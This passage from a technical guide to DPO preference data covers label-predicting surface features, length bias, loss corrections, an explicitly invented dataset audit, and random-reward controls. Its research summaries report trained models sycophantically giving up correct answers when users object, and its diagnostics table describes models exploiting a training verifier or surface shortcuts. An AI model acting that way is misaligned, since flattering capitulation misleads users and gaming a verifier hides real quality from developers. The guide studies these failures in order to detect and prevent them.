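If 80% of chosen outputs and 30% of rejected outputs have a list, and the two are independent, then only the chosen output has one in 56% of pairs, and the guess is right. In another 38%, both or neither have one, and a coin flip is right half the time. The guess is therefore right in 75% of pairs overall. Curci and colleagues assume independence in their proof, but the formula holds without it, because the share of pairs in which only the chosen output has the feature, minus the share in which only the rejected one does, always equals the difference in rates, $a-b$.

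A model can lower the loss a lot by learning only a feature like this. If it raised the implicit reward of every output with a list by 2.23 and learned nothing else, the average loss on these pairs would fall from 0.693 to about 0.46.

Rates for a whole dataset can hide the problem. Suppose lists appear in 80% of chosen and 30% of rejected outputs in maths, with the rates reversed in an equal number of programming pairs. Both overall rates are then 55%, and the formula gives 0.5. But the model can distinguish the two kinds of task from the prompt, and within each kind, the use of lists still predicts the label 75% of the time.

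### One pair of models or a pool of them

Surface features can become especially predictive of which response was chosen when one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, as in delta learning. Geng and colleagues argue that training on two responses of different quality can improve a model even if the model could already write something as good as the better response. They used the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to write the chosen responses and the 1.5-billion-parameter version to write the rejected ones, with no judge.

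Training a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on these pairs raised its average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 pairs, which came from much stronger models with GPT-4o as judge, raised it to 63.0. GPT-4o rated the larger model's response better in 80.5% of the new pairs, and training on the same pairs relabelled with GPT-4o's preferences gave an average of 62.9. However, training on pairs that preferred a 72-billion-parameter model's responses over those of a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made the trained model worse.

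*Olmo 3* (2025) reports similar benefits from pairing responses from a large and a small Qwen 3 model. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, further fine-tuning on the larger model's responses lowered the average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. For a version that answers without long reasoning, these pairs raised the average from 51.9 to 57.6, pairs judged by GPT-4.1 raised it to 57.4, and both kinds together raised it to 60.4.

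Curci and colleagues got much poorer results from fixed pairs of models. They started from an existing preference dataset whose responses came from many models and whose labels came from a judge. Keeping the prompts, they replaced the responses with those of one larger and one smaller model from the same family, and repeated this with five different pairs. In a third version, nine models wrote the responses. The researchers sorted these models into three tiers by benchmark scores and always preferred the response from the higher tier, again with no judge. The table gives the average change over seven benchmarks, in percentage points:

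| Model trained | Many models, with a judge | Fixed pair, average of five | Nine models, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B Instruct | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B Chat | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

More generators helped three of the four models, but the benefit came from IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. On the other six benchmarks, the four models gained an average of 0.1 points with nine generators and 0.2 with fixed pairs. Much of the original data's advantage may therefore come from the judge rather than the variety of models.

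Curci and colleagues tested how well a simple classifier could tell chosen from rejected responses to GSM8K problems using 11 formatting features, such as bold text, numbered lists and the number of LaTeX symbols. For an Olmo 2 pair with almost no difference in length, the classifier had an AUROC of 83%, meaning it ranked a random chosen response above a random rejected one 83% of the time. For another pair, picked as an extreme case, the AUROC was 100%.

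The models also learned to order the fixed pairs much more easily than the judged pairs. Their implicit rewards agreed with the labels about 27 percentage points more often, without a matching gain on benchmarks. Curci and colleagues read this as a sign that the models were exploiting style. That is plausible, but they didn't test what happens when the style differences are removed, and a more consistent gap in quality would also make pairs easier to order.

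It isn't clear why the two groups disagree. Curci and colleagues mostly trained finished chat models, and they didn't test the Qwen 2.5 pair that worked best for Geng and colleagues. But they also trained the 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model that the dataset was made for, which gained 4.8 points from the judged data and lost 0.1 from fixed pairs. Geng and colleagues found no such difference on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2, with averages of 54.8 and 55.0. A fixed pair of models can clearly produce useful training data, but I wouldn't rely on one alone when judged or verified pairs from several models are available.

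### Traits passed on by the source

The choice of models can also transmit behaviour that is almost invisible in the data. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied models that abandon a correct answer when the user objects. They tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with 11 different objections on multiple-choice questions it had answered correctly. The model gave up its answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. With only the delta learning pairs, it did so 35% of the time. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs reduced the rate to 0.6%.

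The larger Qwen model, which wrote the chosen responses, gave in 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Yet a search of about 260,000 pairs found only 11 in which the user corrected a fact, and in those both responses went along with the request. Removing the 60,000 pairs that a detection method linked most closely to the behaviour didn't reduce it. Balancing length and formatting would probably not have helped either. Pairs that GPT-4.1 selected from the responses of 23 models increased the behaviour less than half as much, probably because no single model dominated the chosen responses.

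A verifier can weaken the link between source and label because it sorts responses by result, not by source, but some of the link remains if one model passes more often. Suppose model A passes 80% of the time, model B passes 40%, and each supplies half the samples. A then writes 67% of the passes but only 25% of the failures, so guessing the label from the source alone is right 71% of the time. Pairing each model's passes with its own failures reduces this to 50%.

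### What the verifier selects

Sampling both outputs from one policy removes the difference in source, but features such as length and style can still predict which output is chosen. Any feature correlated with passing the verifier will be more common among the chosen outputs than the rejected ones. If 2% of passes and 30% of failures hit the length limit, truncation alone predicts the label with 64% accuracy.

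The verifier's own errors can add a signal. Suppose the solve rate is 50%, and half of a policy's outputs, correct and incorrect alike, write the answer in words. If the verifier wrongly fails 20% of the correct answers written in words and makes no other errors, answers in words make up 44% of passes and 55% of failures. Wording then predicts the label with 55% accuracy, which is a weak signal but has the same direction throughout the data.

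Other features do correlate with correctness in the current policy. In the online DPO runs whose outputs collapsed in length, short responses were more often correct, and a summary that leaves things out has fewer claims for a verifier to mark as wrong. Training on accurate labels can then still push the model towards a shortcut.

The formula should use rates from the finished pairs, not from all passes and failures. The model may produce many long failures on a prompt it never solves, but none of them enters a pair.

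Dropping truncated outputs, as Curci and colleagues did, removes the clearest signal but not the whole difference in length, because rambling failures that end just below the limit stay in the data.

### How length enters the loss

Length also affects training through the loss itself, because a longer output adds more token log-ratios to its total. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01 in both outputs of a pair. A chosen output of 500 tokens gains 5 and a rejected output of 100 tokens gains 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin grows by 0.4, even though training hasn't favored good tokens over bad ones. If the lengths were swapped, the same change would reduce the margin by 0.4.

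Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that this makes DPO overestimate the reward of long chosen responses and underestimate that of short ones, which makes models wordy. They also argue that long chosen responses contribute more to the gradient, but this is only partly true because a pair's weight falls as its margin grows.

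One correction divides each log-ratio by the output's length:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{h(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{h(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right]\right)$$

In the example, both outputs then gain 0.01 and the margin stays the same. Dividing by length makes the log-ratios much smaller, so $\beta$ has to be larger. Curci and colleagues used 5 and 10. The division also gives each token more weight in a short output, so a change to one token has five times the effect in a 100-token output that it has in a 500-token one.

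Lu and colleagues prefer another correction, SamPO, because averaging smooths out the variation between tokens. SamPO randomly picks as many tokens from the longer output as the shorter one has, then sums the log-ratios for each output over that number of tokens.

Neither correction changes which outputs are in the data. If the chosen outputs are usually longer, they continue at many points where a shorter answer would have ended, and DPO can still make continuing more probable. Curci and colleagues used the length-normalised loss in all their experiments, and their fixed pairs still did poorly.

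### Balancing length when choosing pairs

A developer can remove much of the length difference before training. In Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, the model's own implicit reward ranks its responses, and the highest and lowest form a pair. The chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. The researchers then ranked the responses by

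$$\hat r(x,y) - \alpha\,|y|$$

where $|y|$ is the length in characters, and searched for the $\alpha$ that brought the average difference closest to zero. At $\alpha = 0.023$, it was −21 characters. The search only requires ranking the same responses again, so it takes little compute.

With a pass-fail verifier, a length penalty must not override the verdict, or a short failure could rank above a long pass. The developer can instead use length only for choosing which pass to pair with which failure. If the passes have 210 and 400 tokens and the failures have 380 and 900, pairing the 400-token pass with the 380-token failure leaves a difference of only 20 tokens. An average length difference near zero across all pairs isn't sufficient, because longer chosen outputs in maths could offset shorter ones in programming.

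A simpler rule is to discard pairs with a large difference in length. In a fifth of the delta learning pairs for Olmo 3, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. The developers discarded pairs that differed by more than 100 tokens, but only for chat and multi-turn conversations. Responses became much shorter, and scores on mathematics fell. After reinforcement learning, however, the model that had started with shorter responses performed better. *Olmo 3* suggests that this model made better use of the fixed 8,000-token limit per response.

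The lower maths scores show that extra length isn't always padding. A model may need the longer answer's steps to reach the solution, so a length limit that suits conversation can remove useful reasoning from maths pairs.

### Correcting a known bias in the loss

Instead of changing the data, a developer can tell the loss which feature to discount. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, short for bias-adjusted DPO, add a learned number $\theta$ for the feature:

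$$-\log\sigma(M + \theta\,\Delta)$$

Here $M$ is the usual DPO margin. $\Delta$ is 1 if only the chosen output has the feature, −1 if only the rejected output has it, and 0 otherwise. The pair's gradient weight becomes $\sigma(-M-\theta\Delta)$. With $\theta = 0.8$ and a margin of zero, the weight is 0.31 when only the chosen output has the feature, 0.69 when only the rejected one does, and 0.5 when both or neither do. Training therefore gives less weight to pairs whose preference the feature could explain than to pairs that go against it.

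Ferrara and colleagues tested this on human judgements, counting a response as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other in the pair. They compared it with SamPO and with R-DPO, a 2024 method from Park and colleagues that adds a fixed length term to the loss. The "gap" below is the accuracy of the model's implicit reward on pairs that differ in length, minus its accuracy on pairs that don't. A gap near zero suggests the model no longer relies on length.

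| Training | Tokens per response, 0.5B model | Gap | Tokens per response, 8B model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | 378 | 0.095 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.088 | 383 | 0.061 |
| R-DPO | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 |
| BA-DPO, one $\theta$ for all annotators | 341 | 0.019 | 344 | 0.034 |

SamPO reduced the gap but made responses longer than ordinary DPO did. R-DPO, run at a quarter of its published strength, reduced length the most, but its negative gap suggests that it taught the models to favour short responses. At full strength, it cut the smaller model's responses to 138 tokens, and the share with Markdown formatting rose to 70%, compared with 62% under DPO, apparently because suppressing the length shortcut strengthened the formatting one. BA-DPO removed about half of the added length and most of the gap, though these comparisons come from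 its own developers.

BA-DPO hasn't had a comparable test on verifier results, where its main limitation would matter more. Ferrara and colleagues prove that it's impossible to tell from preference labels whether a feature makes responses better or annotators merely like it, so the developer has to decide which features to discount. By default, BA-DPO keeps those features about as common as they were in the reference policy. If a developer applied it to truncation, the model might never learn to finish its answers.

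The method also fails when a feature predicts the label perfectly. If every chosen output has a marker that no rejected output has, $\theta$ can grow without limit and every pair's weight shrinks towards zero. The loss then can't separate quality from style without new pairs in which the better output isn't the only one with the marker.

For pairs built from verifier results, it is therefore better to start with the data. A developer can count features before training, and matched pairs work with any loss. However, matching discards some pairs, and pairs may be scarce on hard prompts. A correction in the loss keeps those pairs but covers only the features that the developer names, and tuning a fixed penalty like R-DPO's takes a training run for each value tried. Blank and colleagues also traced sycophantic agreement to the source models, and six other preference losses, including one that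 normalises for length, produced at least as much of it as DPO.

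## Checking a set of pairs before and after training

Most faults in a set of pairs are detectable, some in the data and others only in the trained model. The following example of a full check, including its numbers, is invented. A developer uses a 7-billion-parameter model to sample eight solutions to each of several thousand maths problems, marks them with an answer checker and keeps one pair per problem. The second round yields 3,000 pairs.

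Before examining the pairs, the developer sets two limits. The set fails if the 95% interval for the share of wrong chosen outputs extends above 10%, or if surface features alone identify the chosen output more than 60% of the time. These limits are judgement calls, but setting them in advance makes it harder to excuse a bad result.

### What to record for each pair

Each pair needs a record of its prompt, the version of the model that generated the outputs, the round, the version of the verifier, and the raw verdict, which is everything the verifier returned, such as the answer it extracted and any error message. With the raw verdict, the developer can tell a timeout from a wrong answer and regrade old outputs after fixing the verifier.

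Verma also logs the type of each failure. In the logs for an agent that answers questions by searching, many failures on one benchmark came from an imprecise final answer, although the agent had found the right evidence. On another benchmark, the search had missed rare facts. A model would learn different things from pairs built from these two kinds of failure. Software versions belong in the record too, because Verma once found that a changed library was why a result wouldn't reproduce.

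Good records also make later experiments possible. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) stores the reasoning behind each label and trains the same model on the same pairs, changing only the source of the labels.

According to the records, an older version of the checker marked 400 of the pairs in the invented set. The developer runs the current version on them and gets the same verdicts.

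### Checking outputs by hand

The developer draws 200 chosen outputs and, separately, 200 rejected ones, because false passes and false fails have different causes. Reviewers see all 400 in random order without the verdicts, which could sway them. They find 24 wrong outputs among the chosen ones:

| Passes among eight samples | Pairs in the set | Chosen outputs checked | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
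| 1 | 600 | 40 | 14 |
| 2 to 4 | 1,100 | 73 | 8 |
| 5 to 7 | 1,300 | 87 | 2 |
| All | 3,000 | 200 | 24 |

The estimated error rate is 12%. For a sample of $n$ outputs with an observed share $\hat p$, the Wilson method gives the 95% interval

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

which here runs from about 8% to 17%, so the set fails the first limit. Counting by solve rate shows where the trouble is. When a problem had only one pass, 35% of the checked passes were wrong, although with 40 outputs the interval is wide, from 22% to 50%. Among the rejected outputs, 10 of 200 were correct, or 5%.

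The developer runs every chosen output through a second checker, a language model that reads the whole solution, and drops the 310 pairs whose chosen output the checker rejects. That leaves 2,690 pairs.

### Predicting the label from surface features

Next, the developer trains a small classifier to predict which output in a pair was chosen from only the differences in length, number of formulas, lists, bold text and similar features. The developer holds out a fifth of the problems for testing, so the classifier can't succeed by memorising problems.

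It predicts the label correctly 74% of the time, so the set fails the second limit as well. A single feature would have to be 48 percentage points more common among either the chosen or the rejected solutions to predict the label that well. Length alone predicts it correctly 71% of the time, because the chosen solutions are usually shorter.

More pairs of the same kind wouldn't help. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) explains that DPO's reliance on surface features depends on the distribution of the pairs, not on their number. It recommends adding ties, which are pairs of equally good outputs that differ only in surface features, with a coin flip deciding which one to label as chosen. For a margin $M$, the average loss on a tie is

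$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(M) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-M)$$

This is lowest at $M = 0$, so ties teach the model to ignore the difference.

The developer has spare passes and failures for most problems, so matching is simpler. For each problem, the developer pairs the pass and failure closest in length, using only passes that both checkers accept, and drops 240 problems without a close match. The classifier's accuracy falls to 57%. Pushing it to 50% could remove useful pairs, since stopping halfway makes a solution both short and wrong.

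### Looking for test problems

Test problems can leak into the pairs or into the model's original training data. To find leaks in the pairs, the developer searches them for long runs of words that also appear in the test set, and for test problems with only the names or numbers changed. The search finds 50 pairs, and removing them leaves 2,400.

Developers usually can't inspect a model's original training data, but the model's behaviour can show that the data included test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500 and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Neither model did so for any problem in a newly released benchmark. The invented model completes only one of its 500 test problems word for word, so the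 developer keeps the test.

The developer then hand-checks a fresh sample of 200 chosen outputs, because the old sample prompted the repairs and no longer represents the set. Nine are wrong, which gives an interval of about 2% to 8% for the error rate. The repaired set passes both limits.

### What to watch during training

The margin can look good while the model gets worse, so the developer needs to plot the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected outputs separately. Maths pairs are especially prone to this problem because, as *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out, their correct and incorrect solutions share many tokens.

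For the invented run, the developer holds back 200 pairs to measure log-probabilities and uses 300 separate problems to measure the pass rate. With $\beta = 0.1$, the averages are:

| Step | Log-probability, chosen | Log-probability, rejected | Margin | Pass rate | Tokens per answer | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −210 | −215 | 0 | 52% | 410 | 0.40 |
| 100 | −206 | −231 | 2.0 | 58% | 402 | 0.37 |
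| 200 | −214 | −258 | 3.9 | 59% | 398 | 0.34 |
| 300 | −241 | −305 | 5.9 | 55% | 361 | 0.21 |

The margin is largest at step 300, but by then the chosen outputs have become much less probable, the answers are shorter and the pass rate has fallen. The pass rate at step 200 is one point higher than at step 100, which is well within sampling error. The developer keeps the checkpoint from step 100 because it differs less from the starting model.

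Fixed rules help with this choice. In VERI-DPO, a study of hospital summaries, Liu and colleagues picked the version with the fewest contradicted claims on development data. That version also had to keep at least 95% of the original length, lose no more than half a claim per summary on average, and pass a quality check at least 80% of the time.

Different failures produce different patterns:

| Pattern | Likely failure | What to check next |
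|---|---|---|
| The margin grows while both log-probabilities fall | Likelihood displacement | Whether the pass rate is falling too |
| The model orders the pairs better and better, but the pass rate stays flat | A surface shortcut | The surface classifier, on the pairs used for training |
| Length changes sharply | A length shortcut, or answers that no longer finish | The share of truncated answers |
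| Entropy approaches zero | Collapse onto a few outputs | Success over several attempts |
| The pass rate rises with the training verifier but not with another | Exploitation of the verifier | Outputs on which the two verifiers disagree |
| The pass rate rises only on training problems | Memorisation or poor transfer | Results on new problems from other sources |

Entropy is the hardest of these to interpret. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with random rewards. They trained with and without clipping, which limits how far a GRPO update can change a token's probability. Entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, but accuracy could improve in both cases. On harder training problems, accuracy did not reliably improve when entropy fell.

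Metrics can fluctuate even in a healthy run. In the reinforcement learning stage of *Olmo 3*, rewards for code fluctuated moderately while the overall reward rose steadily. The model moved gradually away from its reference policy, and its responses grew longer and then levelled off.

### How many test questions and runs

The final test needs problems that were not used to generate pairs, train the model or choose a checkpoint, because accuracy can rise on the training questions while it falls on new ones. It also needs a verifier that was not used to build the pairs. In the invented example, the second checker helped select the chosen outputs, so it is no longer independent. The developer uses a symbolic algebra program instead and settles doubtful cases by hand.

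Small tests can pick the wrong model. Verma first compared versions of a search agent on about 36 questions per benchmark. One version scored 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on Natural Questions, two sets of factual questions. With 500 questions each, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%, and some versions with similar scores swapped places, although the best training method stayed the same. For a true accuracy near 50%, the 95% interval around one score is about:

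| Questions | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 36 | ±16.3 points |
| 100 | ±9.8 points |
| 500 | ±4.4 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points |

Verma treats 500 questions as enough to detect a gap of five points. That is optimistic for two separate tests, because both scores are uncertain and the margin of error for their difference is about ±6.2 points. Giving both models the same questions helps. If the new model alone solves $b$ of $n$ problems and the old one alone solves $c$, the difference in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$, with standard error

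$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

In a hypothetical run with 500 test problems, the new model solves 70 that the old one fails and fails 40 that the old one solves. The gain is 6 percentage points, with an interval of 1.9 to 10.1. Treating the two scores as separate samples would widen the interval to −0.2 to 12.2, which includes zero.

The formula assumes the problems are independent. Liu and colleagues had 120 test prompts from only 20 patients, so they averaged the results for each patient before calculating intervals. Results for maths problems made from the same template need to be averaged in a similar way.

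Adding test questions doesn't correct for differences in test conditions. Verma reports two sets of results for the same agent, 30.8% and 23.1%, each with 500 questions per benchmark. The cause is still unknown, but possible causes include the answer extraction and the search index. In another of Verma's comparisons, a trained model led its starting version by 16.7 points when both used greedy decoding, but trailed it by 23.6 points when both reasoned at length before answering. Both models should therefore be tested with the same script and the settings that users will have.

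Training also varies with the random seed, which sets things like the order of the data. Verma accepts a single run for measurements such as speed, but not for a two-point gain in accuracy, and retracted an earlier claim about model compression that was based on one seed.

### What the control runs rule out

A gain over the starting model doesn't show that the pairs caused it. Three comparisons narrow down the explanation:

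- Fine-tuning on the chosen outputs alone shows how much comes from imitating them, without any rejected outputs.
- Picking the best of several samples from the old model shows whether training achieved more than selection could.
- DPO on the same pairs with random labels shows how much comes from training on this kind of text at all, regardless of which output is better.

The second comparison must select samples using only information available in normal use. Selecting them using the known answers gives the old model credit for every problem it can solve at least once in eight attempts, so a majority vote is fairer.

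Liu and colleagues ran all three. Their verifier needs only the patient's records, so it could fairly pick the best of eight summaries. The share of contradicted claims was:

| Model | Verifier used for the pairs | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.7% | 11.6% |
| Fine-tuned on chosen summaries | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Original, best of eight | 3.4% | 8.3% |
| VERI-DPO | 1.9% | 6.4% |

Fine-tuning explains little of the gain. Selection explains more, but it needs eight summaries for every prompt and still does worse than the trained model. The third comparison used two random candidates, labelled at random, for each of the same 1,513 prompts. Over three seeds, GPT-4o marked 10.2% of claims from models trained on these pairs as contradicted, compared with 7.4% for the full method with the same seeds. The models trained on random pairs also repeated themselves almost five times as much.

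A control is most informative when it changes only one thing. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026), which trains agents to follow rules, uses the same chosen trajectories, settings and starting model in all its DPO runs. The main version cuts each rejected trajectory just after the first forbidden action. A control cuts it at a random turn instead, to test whether the position of the cut matters.

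*Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025) compares verifier-guided selection with uniformly random selection. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model, random selection changed accuracy from 76.2% to 75.3% on MATH and from 83.4% to 84.0% on GSM8K. Guided selection reached 77.7% and 86.2%. Because random selection also improved GSM8K accuracy by 0.6 points, a developer who skipped that control would have wrongly credited the verifier with the full 2.8-point gain on GSM8K.

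### When random rewards improve a model

Random labels might seem too weak a control to bother with. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, showed otherwise for online reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and measured the gain on MATH-500:

| What earned the reward | Gain |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's majority answer | 27.1 points |
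| A known wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Chance | 21.4 points |
| The right format | 13.8 points |

Training this model with random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct ones, but random rewards often didn't improve Llama 3 or OLMo 2 models. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which can favour behaviour that the model was already likely to produce. For example, the model wrote out code as part of its reasoning, without running it, in 65% of answers before training and over 90% afterwards.

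Wu and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to leaked test problems, which such training might help the model recall. To test this, they generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, correct rewards improved Qwen steadily, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made accuracy collapse. They also found that the official chat format lowered Qwen's starting score on MATH-500, so much of the apparent gain only brought the model back to what it could already score without that format.

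Neither explanation covers every case. Chen and colleagues found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and that Qwen often improved more without clipping. Random rewards also raised a distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before training became unstable and accuracy dropped. They argue that strong models benefit more because they write fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. That explains why random rewards harm a strong model less, but not why it improves, since on average random rewards favour neither correct nor wrong answers.

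The latest experiments suggest that the gain depends on the state of the model before training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of general pre-training and one from slightly later, after some training on more carefully selected data. Each version was trained 16 times on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the earlier version, that version gained an average of 0.6 points on synthetic arithmetic and the later one gained 4.5. The later version's best run rose from 13.5% to 80%, so that run alone would have suggested a much larger effect than the average did.

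In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the maths questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a problem step by step. In some runs, the accuracy of a later OLMo 2 version still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never passed 23%. There were no problems to learn from, so the training probably made the model use skills it already had.

Gupta and Joshi consider the dispute open because the experiments differ in prompts, clipping and models. All the explanations support the same precautions for developers, which are to include a random control, test more than one model family, and use problems newer than the model.

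DPO should be less prone to this effect because it has no clipping and the updates from randomly labelled pairs tend to cancel. But DPO can still improve a model when the labels are wrong. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on pairs of outputs that a smaller Nemotron produced for one set of 3,500 maths problems. The model's maths average rose from about 71.1% to 73.0% when correct outputs were preferred to wrong ones, and to 71.9% when both outputs were wrong. Preferring wrong outputs to correct ones also helped, giving a score between 71.9% and 73.0%.

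At least 0.8 of the 1.9 points therefore didn't depend on choosing correct answers over wrong ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer, though differences in style could have contributed.

### The decision on the invented set

The developer trains three models with different seeds for each method and tests them all on the same 500 unseen problems:

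| Model | Three runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Original, one answer | – | 51.8% |
| Original, majority vote of eight | – | 58.2% |
| Fine-tuned on chosen outputs | 53.0%, 53.6%, 54.2% | 53.6% |
| DPO, random labels | 51.4%, 52.4%, 54.0% | 52.6% |
| DPO, repaired pairs | 57.0%, 57.8%, 58.6% | 57.8% |

The weakest run on the repaired pairs beats the strongest random run by three points, and the average lead is 5.2 points. Fine-tuning accounts for less than a third of the six-point gain. The trained model does about as well with one answer as the old model did with eight. This avoids most of the sampling, but it isn't evidence that the trained model can solve new kinds of problem.

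The developer accepts the set. If the random-label runs had averaged 57%, the developer should have rejected it, however clean the pairs looked, and found out what else in training had raised the score.
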